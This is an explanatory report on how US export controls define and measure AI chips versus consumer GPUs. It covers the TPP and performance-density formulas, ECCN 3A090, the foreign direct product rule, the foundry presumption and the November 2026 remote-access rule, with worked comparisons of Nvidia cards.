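# Defining controlled AI hardware: separating consumer chips from machine learning chips in law and in practice

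## How consumer and AI hardware overlap, and how export controls work

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images in video games. The same family of chips now trains and runs most artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to get a license before sending the most powerful of these chips to China.

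A rule of that kind needs a definition that separates data center chips, which companies install in servers, from consumer GPUs, which people buy to play games. The two are hard to separate because they share much of their design and usually come from the same company. Nvidia accounts for over 80% of desktop GPU sales and over 90% of data center GPU sales, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

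### Why games and neural networks need the same arithmetic

A game describes a scene as a mesh of triangles. For every frame, the GPU multiplies the coordinates of each corner by a matrix, a small grid of numbers, to find where that corner falls on the screen. It then runs a short program called a shader to work out the light and color of each pixel. A 4K screen has about eight million pixels, and one pixel's color rarely depends on another's, so the GPU can work on thousands at once.

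A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, involves much the same work. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned values (the weights) and passes the result on. Every number in the result is a separate sum of products, so a chip with thousands of small cores can compute many of them at the same time. An ordinary central processor has far fewer cores and computes them much more slowly.

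Del Sozzo and colleagues trace how Nvidia adapted its graphics chips for AI in stages. In 2006 it replaced its separate circuits for corners and pixels with one set of general cores, which scientists could also program. In 2017 it added tensor cores, circuits that process a block of a matrix at once. The first version could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock. That takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, and a general core does one per tick.

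Manufacturers cannot simply leave tensor cores out of gaming cards, because games now depend on them. According to Nvidia's description of RTX Blackwell, the design behind its 2025 gaming cards, the GPU can draw a frame at low resolution and use a neural network to fill in the detail. The latest version of that feature uses a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. With another feature, the card itself trains tiny neural networks on live data while the game is running, to estimate how light bounces around a room.

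Some gaming and data center cards use the same chip. Nvidia sold the GA102 in the GeForce RTX 3090 for gamers and in the A40 for data centers. In the Blackwell generation, the GB202 is in both the GeForce RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which Del Sozzo and colleagues count among its data center GPUs. Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, such as the B200 and B300, are separate chips, but they are closely related to the gaming ones. In slides for the 2025 Hot Chips conference, Nvidia (2025) labeled the gaming version "same architecture, optimized for neural rendering".

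### Precision, training and inference

A GPU's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. FP16 is a 16-bit floating-point number (one with a movable decimal point), while FP8 and FP4 use eight bits and four. Four bits can express only 16 values, but neural networks work well with imprecise numbers, especially after training. Nvidia's four-bit format attaches a shared scale to each group of 16 values. Nvidia reports that accuracy with this format is often less than about 1% below FP8, and that it uses up to about 3.5 times less memory than FP16.

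Halving the number of bits used to represent each number usually doubles a chip's speed. The RTX 5090 reaches 419 teraFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second) at 16 bits (FP16), 838 at 8 bits (FP8) and 1,676 at 4 bits (FP4). A chip therefore has no single speed that a regulator could write into a rule, and the US score for chips, total processing performance, multiplies the rate of operations by their bit length.

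Advertised speeds can also mislead because manufacturers often quote a rate that depends on skipping some of the work. Recent tensor cores can do this, and double their speed, if at least two of every four neighboring values are zero. Nvidia lists 1,979 teraFLOPS at FP16 on this basis for the H100, a data center chip it introduced in 2022. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide from a GPU rental company, lists the ordinary or "dense" rate as 989. The US rules count only dense rates.

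A chip's usefulness for AI depends on its computing rate, memory and interconnect (the links through which chips exchange data when they work on one task). Training and inference use these differently.

Training sets a network's weights. Software runs examples through the network, measures the error, works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts all the weights slightly, repeating the process an enormous number of times. This requires fast computation and enough memory to hold the weights, the corrections and a lot of intermediate data. A large model needs thousands of chips, which have to share their corrections at every step. If the links between them are slow, expensive processors sit idle.

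Inference is the use of the finished network, for example to answer a question. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in the simplest designs the chip has to read every weight from memory for each token. A model with eight billion weights stored at FP16 fills 16 gigabytes (GB). A card that reads 1,792 GB per second can read those weights at most 112 times a second, so one user gets at most 112 tokens a second, however fast the tensor cores are. Serving many users at once uses more of the tensor cores' capacity, because each reading of the weights serves all the users.

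Memory is becoming a tighter limit than computing speed. Across Nvidia's data center GPUs from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the dense FP16 rate doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took well over three years to double. This is one reason most data center AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory with a very wide connection to the processor. Gaming cards use GDDR, which is cheaper and slower.

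### One gaming card beside one data center chip

The figures below are Nvidia's dense rates for the RTX 5090 and for the SXM version of the H100, the one for large servers.

| | RTX 5090 (consumer GPU) | H100 SXM (data center chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing rate, FP16 | 419 teraFLOPS (209.5 with 32-bit sums) | 989 teraFLOPS |
| Computing rate, FP8 | 838 teraFLOPS (419 with 32-bit sums) | 1,979 teraFLOPS |
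| Memory size | 32 GB, GDDR7 | 80 GB, HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Interconnect | PCIe Gen 5 slot | NVLink, 900 GB/s; PCIe Gen 5 slot, 128 GB/s |
| Launch price | $1,999 | No list price; about $25,000 to $30,000 in 2023 for the cheapest version |

The card has two FP16 rates because a matrix multiplication adds up long rows of products, and the chip can keep the running total in either 16 or 32 bits. Using 32 bits is more accurate but halves the speed. Training normally calls for the more accurate totals. With 32-bit totals, the H100 is almost five times as fast as the card at FP16; with 16-bit totals, it is a little over twice as fast. The H100's memory bandwidth is also higher, but less than double the card's.

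The two differ more sharply in their interconnect. The RTX 5090 communicates through PCIe, the standard slot in a desktop computer. The H100 uses both PCIe and NVLink, Nvidia's proprietary connection between GPUs, which carries seven times as much data as PCIe.

However, a dollar spent on the RTX 5090 buys roughly three to six times as much FP16 computing as a dollar spent on the H100. This range understates the RTX 5090's advantage, because the H100 price is for a slower version than the one in the table. The RTX 5090's launch price comes from The FPS Review, a hardware news site. The H100 price is a street price from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs*, since Nvidia publishes no list prices for its data center chips.

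The H100 is also a generation older than the card. Nvidia's Hot Chips slides list the Blackwell Ultra, a data center chip of the card's generation, with 288 GB of memory, 8,000 GB/s of bandwidth and 15,000 teraFLOPS at FP4. That is about nine times the card's memory and FP4 rate. Nvidia also joins 72 of these chips in one rack to work as a unit. A new gaming card is closer to the data center chips of a few years ago than to current ones, so a fixed technical limit that once covered only data center chips will in time cover gaming cards too.

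### How an export control works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US export rules for goods with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Suppose a trader in California wants to send a server with eight H100s to a company in Shenzhen.

The trader starts with the Commerce Control List, which describes goods mostly by what they can do and gives each entry an export control classification number (ECCN). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created two entries for AI hardware, ECCN 3A090 for advanced computing chips and ECCN 4A090 for computers and components that contain them. The server falls under 4A090.

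Whether a listed item needs a license depends on where it is going and who will receive it, so a list entry alone does not forbid a sale. BIS groups countries by the concern they raise, and Country Group D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong; the chip rules name Macau separately. According to May 2026 guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the license requirement also applies to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau. For example, a listed server bound for Frankfurt would need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent were headquartered in Beijing.

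A license permits a particular transaction, and whether an exporter gets one depends largely on the policy officials use to review applications. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a presumption of denial for most applications to send these chips to China, meaning it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips to case-by-case review.

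Licenses can also carry conditions. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes the conditions for Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100. Applicants must certify that total shipments to China will not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users, and they must identify downstream users. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can reliably check this once the chips are in China.

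A license exception lets an exporter send a controlled item without applying for an individual license if the transaction meets conditions written into the rules. The available exceptions change over time. The rule of November 2026 removed several and kept one, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

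The control also stays with the goods after they leave the United States. It covers reexports, which move an item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within one foreign country. If a firm in Malaysia lawfully buys the server and later sells it to a company in Shenzhen, the second sale needs its own license. This part of the law matters a great deal for products as small and easy to resell as graphics cards, and it is also the hardest part to enforce.

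### What the boundary is for

Where to draw the line between gaming and AI hardware depends on its purpose. The line has at least three purposes, and they favor drawing it in different places.

BIS said in 2022 that it wanted to deny a rival state large AI clusters. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its citizens. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that under the chip limits of 2025, the best Nvidia chip available in the United States scored 23.6 times as high as the best one Nvidia could freely export. The gap shrank to 3.54 times once Washington agreed to H200 sales. These scores are for single chips and leave out memory and the number of chips a buyer can collect. A buyer who can link twenty weaker chips can make up much of the difference, which is why gaming cards matter to denial.

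Tracking dangerous AI development is a different task. It aims to identify early anyone, in any country, who is gathering enough computing power to build a hazardous system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which lawyers call the AI Diffusion Rule, partly served this aim by requiring licenses worldwide and controlling the weights of certain advanced models. But because it was an export rule, it did little to cover data centers run by American companies in the United States. Tracking focuses on large concentrations of hardware, such as ten thousand graphics cards in one building, rather than individual cards.

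A good rule would leave ordinary buyers such as gamers, students and small firms alone, but their interests conflict with enforcement whenever officials lower a limit to stop evasion. Tang and Tran report that members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that a developer might split one large job across about ten clusters. A monitoring threshold would then have to be ten times lower to catch it, and cloud companies would have to log and verify many lawful customers. Other members replied that a well-chosen threshold would still affect only very large and costly installations.

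The RTX 5090 is where these purposes clash. Denial argues for controlling it, given how much computing it offers per dollar. A tracking system would ignore the card and count the cards in a building, and a rule meant to spare ordinary buyers would leave it on the shop shelf. US policy has not settled the matter. Tang and Tran find it unclear whether Washington wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely shape the conditions under which it develops, and the main rules so far have moved in both directions:

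- October 2022: BIS created entries 3A090 and 4A090 and required a license to send the items to China.
- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the definition of a controlled chip.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with license requirements for advanced chips worldwide.
- May 2025: BIS announced, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
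- January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, added license requirements for more countries and extended the controls to remote access.

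## Legal powers and the burden of proof

BIS can tighten a chip rule one year and drop it the next because Congress gave the executive branch wide discretion over exports and gave the courts little role. Under the same system, the companies that design, make and sell chips do most of the work of sorting them.

### The statute and the courts

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Act's broad purposes include controlling items that could serve military programs threatening the United States or its allies, contribute to the spread of weapons, or undermine US foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. BIS wrote the definition of an AI chip in entry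 3A090 and can change it without new legislation, because the Act does not define the term or set a performance limit.

ECRA also lets the government list foreign persons and end uses that it considers a threat and restrict exports to them, a power BIS cites in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A graphics card below every technical limit may therefore still need a license if the customer is on the Entity List, the main US list of restricted foreign companies.

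Most federal agencies have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before they finalize it. ECRA exempts BIS from this requirement, and BIS claims a second exemption for rules that involve military or foreign affairs. BIS often asks for comments anyway, but after the rule is in force. The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, and Morrison Foerster gives January 19, 2027 as the deadline for comments.

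ECRA's limits on court review matter more. Companies normally challenge a federal rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows judges to strike down rules that are arbitrary or badly reasoned. ECRA removes that option, so a chipmaker cannot ask a judge to decide whether BIS should have set a performance limit at 6,000 instead of 4,800.

A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute, but such a case is hard to win. The government put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labor. The company argued that ECRA did not permit a listing on human rights grounds. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the listing because the company had not shown that the government was violating a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. An argument about which side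 of a technical line a gaming card falls on would be weaker still, since the statute does not set that line.

Policy can change quickly because so little constrains it. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to certain affiliates. It suspended that rule six weeks later and has since prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. Other parts of the government can also draft the rules. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the November 2026 rule. That rule allows the Secretary of Commerce to add countries to the new license requirement after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

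### Chips made outside the United States

Export law would do little to control AI chips if it covered only goods that leave American ports. TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips other companies design), manufactures Nvidia's H100 in Taiwan. A chip can go from there to a server factory in Malaysia and on to a customer without entering the United States.

BIS reaches these chips through the foreign direct product rule. The rule treats a foreign-made item as subject to US law if US technology or software produced it directly, or if the factory, or a major piece of equipment in it, is itself a product of US technology. The version for advanced computing chips works in steps:

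1. The chip, or the computer that contains it, has to match an entry such as 3A090 or 4A090.
2. Its production has to depend on the US technology, software or equipment that the rule lists. Almost every leading chip factory uses machines from American suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so advanced chips nearly always meet this condition.
3. Its destination has to fall within the rule's geographic scope.

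If a chip meets all of these conditions, it is subject to the EAR, much as if it had come from the United States, but it does not automatically need a license.

The geographic scope of the chip controls has grown. BIS began with China in 2022 and in 2023 added the rest of Country Group D:5 and Groups D:1 and D:4, which cover countries of national security and missile concern. The AI Diffusion Rule made the scope worldwide. BIS rescinded most of that rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development. An advanced chip made in Taiwan therefore remains subject to US law even if its first buyer is in France.

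The rule is strong only while chipmakers need American tools. BIS judged that making chips that exceed its 2022 performance limits would be extremely challenging without those tools. A country that builds a full set of its own tools could make chips outside the rule's reach. Enforcement also depends on leverage over foreign companies, since US officials cannot inspect a factory in Taiwan or Korea as they could one in Arizona. TSMC and Samsung have good reason to comply because they need American equipment and customers, but a small trading company may have much less to lose.

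### Who classifies a chip

No official has to examine a new chip before it goes on sale. The maker classifies its own product, usually in this order:

1. It works out the chip's total processing performance and performance density from the design and compares them with the limits in 3A090.
2. It decides whether it designs or markets the chip for data centers. A chip that scores below 4,800 and is not meant for data centers falls outside the main parts of the entry.
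3. If 3A090 does not apply, it checks the chip against the other entries on the control list.
4. If the answer remains unclear, it can ask BIS for an official classification or an advisory opinion.

Distributors and retailers generally rely on the maker to say whether a chip is controlled. This is practical because the maker knows the chip best, but the maker also gains the most from an answer that lets it sell freely. The system deals with this conflict of interest mainly through penalties. A company that ships a controlled chip without a license can face a civil penalty even for an honest mistake, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Before shipment, the company bears the risk of getting the answer wrong, although the government must prove any criminal case beyond reasonable doubt.

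A BIS ruling reduces that risk but does not remove it. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014. Data centers could therefore serve customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a license (Wiley 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). The November 2026 rule narrowed that freedom, so companies that had relied on the opinion for years had to reassess their customers.

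BIS can also overrule a company's own classification in practice by sending it an "is informed" letter requiring a license for certain items, destinations or customers. The letter binds the company immediately, but BIS does not publish it, and a competitor with a similar product is not bound until it receives its own letter or BIS issues a public rule.

Nvidia received such a letter on August 26, 2022, six weeks before BIS published its first AI chip rule. The letter covered the H100 and the older A100. The public learned of it because Nvidia had to inform its investors. BIS used letters again in April 2025 to stop sales of chips that Nvidia and AMD had designed to fit under the published limits.

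Letters suit a fast-moving market because BIS can act before a company ships a large order, but they are a poor way to define a category of hardware. A smaller chip designer cannot compare its product with a limit it has never seen, and outsiders cannot check whether BIS treats similar chips alike. In January 2025 BIS also wrote into the EAR its authority to notify companies that particular foreign-made items are subject to US law under the direct product rule. A foreign factory that has received such a notice can hardly claim to be unsure whether its American machines bring its chips under the EAR.

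A company that applies for a license has to persuade the government to grant it. The January 2026 policy on China is unusually specific about this burden. To get case-by-case review for an H200 or similar chip, an exporter has to certify that US supply is sufficient, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chip's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not rely on the maker's datasheet alone for these sales, although it accepts self-classification almost everywhere else.

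### The foundry presumption

Self-classification fails when the designer lies. A foundry makes chips from a customer's design file, often knowing little about what the finished product will do. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die (a single piece of silicon) made by TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020.

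In 2023 BIS tried to help foundries spot such orders by telling them to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that this was too weak, because chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have another company combine it with other parts into a more powerful product. Some contracts kept foundries from studying the design file, and even those that could read it might struggle to work out the chip's performance.

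BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. Since January 31, 2025, a foundry or packaging firm that wants to ship certain advanced logic chips has to assume that they fall under 3A090.a, the part of the entry that covers the most powerful chips, and that they are for data centers. (A packaging firm mounts one or more dies in a protective housing, sometimes with memory, and tests the result.) The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out that without the data center part of the presumption, a lower-scoring chip could escape control by being treated as a product for another market.

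The presumption covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with lower numbers for newer generations. The presumption also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Factories began mass production at these nodes around 2014, so the definition includes about a decade of advanced processors for phones, cars, networks and games as well as AI.

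A foundry or packaging firm can overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

- An approved or authorized designer supplies a datasheet or other statement of the chip's performance that places it outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package is under the transistor limit.
- A packaging firm on BIS's approved list does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

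The transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole package. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text BIS corrected in February 2025 appears to contain two drafting errors. It gives no higher limit for 2028, so read literally, the limit would drop back to 30 billion that year. Under one paragraph, companies must also presume that a chip is controlled if its count is "below" the limit, whereas BIS's explanation of the rule in January used "exceeding". Only the January wording makes sense, because the other paragraphs clear chips below the limit.

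The foundry can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter by each die's area, then adding up all the dies in the package. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a die of 200 square millimeters counts as 20 billion. Two of them in one package count as 40 billion and fail. Real designs are usually less dense than the process allows, so this method tends to overestimate. In a close case, the foundry can instead use design software to estimate the number from the layout file.

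BIS chose node and transistor count because the companies that make and package chips can check them. Neither measures how useful a chip is for AI or separates gaming from data center hardware. By Nvidia's figures, the H100 data center chip has 80 billion transistors, while the GB202 in the RTX 5090 gaming card has 92 billion. The older GA102, used in both kinds of card, has 28 billion and would fall under the limit.

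The presumption hardly matters for most graphics cards, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all among the 33 approved designers that BIS named in January 2025, and their datasheets are enough to overcome it. It also applies only to foundries and packaging firms, so it creates no new duty for a shop that sells finished cards. Although the presumption covers many kinds of chip, BIS expected the January rule to add only about 375 license applications a year.

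Designers outside the approved list could qualify as authorized if they were headquartered in Taiwan or a partner country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, and had no headquarters or parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. They also had to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry must complete a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight company is the final destination or whether someone seems to be paying too much.

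This status was meant to be temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cutoff from April 13 to December 31, 2026, to give designers more time to apply for approval and BIS more time to process applications. After that date, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied, and only for 180 days after applying.

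### What changed for a designer outside the list

The November 2026 rule left the presumption in place and closed some of the ways around it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the aim as oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced chip factories elsewhere. According to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean technology newspaper, a foundry or packaging firm can no longer rely on a transistor count if the designer, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. In those cases, the designer itself must have approved or authorized status.

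Suppose a Malaysian company designs a processor for network equipment and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. The company has no Chinese owner and is not on the approved list. Its chip uses a 5-nanometer process, has no HBM and contains 15 billion transistors, half the limit.

Until November 18, 2026, the foundry would have had to presume that this was a controlled data center chip. Because the chip was small, the foundry could have overcome that presumption by packaging it in Taiwan and attesting to its 15 billion transistors. It could then have shipped the chip to Malaysia without a license.

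The same attestation no longer helps, because the designer is in Malaysia. The company cannot become an authorized designer either, since Malaysia is not in Country Group A:1 or A:5. The foundry therefore has to treat the chip as 3A090.a, and the November rule requires a license to send such chips to Malaysia. The license exception for chip manufacturing would not help under its January 2025 terms, because it covers 3A090.a chips only if they come from approved or authorized designers. The company has to get onto the approved list or wait for a license, even if the chip is obviously too small to train a large AI model.

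A Dutch company with an identical chip would have a much easier time. The Netherlands is in both partner groups, so the company could be an authorized designer until the end of December, and its foundry could keep using the transistor count after that. For these two companies, the outcome now depends on where the designer is located, though it was supposed to depend on the chip.

이 describes the change as a way to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting AI processors into dies small enough to pass. If the threat is front companies, the customer's identity is relevant evidence. But the change also burdens honest designers in the same places, and the foundries and packaging firms that serve them. Small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor count. Six of the 24 packaging firms on BIS's January 2025 list are South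 Korean.

Approval may also be awkward for such a company. BIS considers an applicant's compliance record, ownership, business relationships and ability to prevent diversion, and may visit its premises. But BIS's January 2025 explanation describes applicants as designers that plan to make chips under 3A090.a, which is a poor fit for a company seeking approval to show that its chips are not controlled.

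SkyeChip, a Malaysian chip designer that was not on the January 2025 list, has been reviewing the new rule with American lawyers and its foundry and packaging partners. According to Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions* (2026), the company told the Malaysian stock exchange that it expected no material effect on its revenue for the financial year ending in March 2027. That estimate is preliminary and covers only the rule's first few months.

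### Sales inside the United States

None of these powers covers an ordinary domestic sale. If a company in Texas buys 5,000 RTX 5090s from a distributor in California and installs them in its own building, it needs no export license, and neither party has to tell BIS. The rules on in-country transfers do not cover the sale either, since they apply only abroad. This would change if the seller knew that the cards were going abroad unlawfully.

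A national registry of powerful chips, or a limit on how many one buyer can acquire, would therefore need some other legal basis.

Congress could pass a law limiting chip purchases within the United States, since the Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce. A 2005 law already limits purchases of cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine, an ingredient in methamphetamine. It caps how much a customer can buy in a day and in a month, and requires shops to check identification and keep a log. A chip law could use the same design, but it would have to define the product, set the limit, name an agency to hold the records and decide how to treat used cards.

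Existing emergency powers are less suitable. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Act could support identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, which the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, but it would not cover a sale between two American companies in which no foreign party has an interest.

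The Defense Production Act comes closer, because it lets the President collect information from industry for national defense and forbids people to hoard materials that the President has designated as scarce. President Biden used the information power in October 2023 to order companies to report large AI models and computing clusters. BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made those reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. The rule would have recorded large installations but not individual cards. The hoarding power could in theory support a purchase limit, but Congress wrote it to deal with shortages, and a court might doubt that it covers a plentiful product that the government considers dangerous.

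In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues discussed an international registry to which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report transfers of AI chips. They recommended excluding small-scale and consumer computing, partly to protect privacy. Bills in Congress, by contrast, have mostly focused on exports. Under the Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, companies could have exported controlled chips only if the chips had a way to verify their location.

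A domestic rule would also face scrutiny that BIS has so far avoided. Unless Congress added exemptions like those in ECRA, the agency would have to publish a draft and answer comments, and buyers could sue. If they did, the agency would have to convince a judge that it had good reasons for controlling a particular gaming card.

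## Measuring a chip: processing performance and performance density

BIS uses two numbers to decide whether a chip is powerful enough to control. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic the whole chip can do, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area. Anyone with the data sheet and the die size can calculate both, and chipmakers now design products with both numbers in mind.

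### The formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of the multiply-and-add steps that make up a matrix multiplication. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" equals the teraFLOPS figure on the data sheet (or TOPS, for whole-number arithmetic). In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

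Halving the bit length usually doubles a chip's rate, so multiplying the rate by the bit length tends to give the same score at every precision. The RTX 5090 scores 6,704 at 16 bits (419 × 16), at 8 bits (838 × 8) and at 4 bits (1,676 × 4). If a chip's scores differ, the highest one counts. If the limit had covered only 16-bit arithmetic, a designer could have met it by slowing only that mode.

BIS's technical notes settle most of the remaining questions:

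- If the two numbers being multiplied have different lengths, the longer one counts. Multiplying a 16-bit value by a 4-bit weight is a 16-bit operation.
- The length of the running total does not count, so a gaming card gets full credit for the faster mode that keeps its totals in 16 bits.
- Rates that depend on skipping zeros (sparsity) do not count.
- The scores of all the processing units on an integrated circuit add up. The US list treats several dies in one package as a single integrated circuit, so Nvidia's two-die B200 gets one score for both dies.
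- The rate is the theoretical maximum, which BIS takes to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

The instruction to add up processing units can be read in more than one way. An Nvidia GPU has general cores as well as tensor cores, and at 32 bits the general cores of an RTX 4090 would have a TPP of about 2,600 by themselves. The usual reading counts only the highest rate, which normally comes from the tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate TPP this way, and Nvidia's Chinese gaming cards are under the limit only on this reading.

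### Why area matters

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die area of 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 19.4.

Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count toward the area. This excludes memory stacks and any older, cheaper silicon that a designer might add to lower the density. Parts of a die that the maker has disabled still count. The H100's chip design has 18,432 general cores, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the products Nvidia sells use only 16,896 or 14,592 of them, partly because of manufacturing defects. Disabling cores lowers the TPP and leaves the area unchanged, so the density falls too.

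The 2022 rule had no density test. It controlled only chips that scored at least 4,800 and had very fast links to other chips, and Nvidia soon sold versions with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the link condition and set the present limits. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule. The bureau disagreed, but still simplified the entry to make the calculation easier.

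If TPP were the only test, a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones. If a designer split the H100 into four equal chips, each would score 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, and together they would do the same arithmetic as the original. Small dies also have a manufacturing advantage, since a larger share of them is usually free of defects. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, high enough to be controlled under the density test.

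This works only down to a TPP of 1,600, where the density test starts. If the designer cuts the H100 into ten, each piece scores 1,583 and falls outside the entry. The buyer then has to supply ten small chips with memory and connect them, which adds expense and reduces speed. Putting all ten in one package would not avoid the controls, because their scores would be added together again.

### The limits

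The current limits in entry 3A090 are as follows.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

BIS has amended the entry several times since 2023 without changing these numbers. It corrected its license table in February 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) and changed only dates in April 2026. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes in the November 2026 rule includes no new performance limits.

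A data center chip therefore falls outside the entry if it scores below 1,600 at any density, below 2,400 with a density under 3.2, or below 4,800 with a density under 1.6. Chips that score below 4,800 are exempt from both paragraphs if the maker does not design or market them for data centers.

The thresholds of 4,800 for processing performance and 5.92 for performance density seem to come from Nvidia's A100, the leading data center chip of 2020. The A100 is slightly above both, with a processing performance of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimeters, which gives a density of 6.04.

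Paragraph b makes it expensive to escape the controls by adding silicon to lower a chip's density. A data center chip that scores 4,000 falls outside paragraph a once its area exceeds 676 square millimeters, but it needs more than 2,500 to fall outside paragraph b as well. That is about three times the largest die that a chip factory can normally print. For the H20, which it designed for China, Nvidia lowered the performance instead. The H20 scores 2,368 on the full-size H100 die, with a density of 2.9, so Nvidia had to use a large piece of advanced silicon for a weak processor.

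### Five chips on the scale

The table applies the formula to Nvidia's advertised rates. These assume sparsity, so the first step is to halve them.

| Chip | Advertised rate | Dense rate × bits | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 3,958 at 8 bits | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| RTX 4090 | 1,321 at 8 bits | 660.5 × 8 | 5,284 | 609 | 8.7 |
| RTX 4090 D | 1,177 at 8 bits | 588.5 × 8 | 4,708 | 609 | 7.7 |
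| RTX 5090 | 3,352 at 4 bits | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 |
| RTX 5090 D | 2,375 at 4 bits | 1,187.5 × 4 | 4,750 | 750 | 6.3 |

Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D for the Chinese market. Both have a processing performance just under 4,800, the 4090 D by about 2% and the 5090 D by about 1%. Nvidia kept them below that level by disabling some of the 4090 D's cores and capping the rate of AI arithmetic on the 5090 D.

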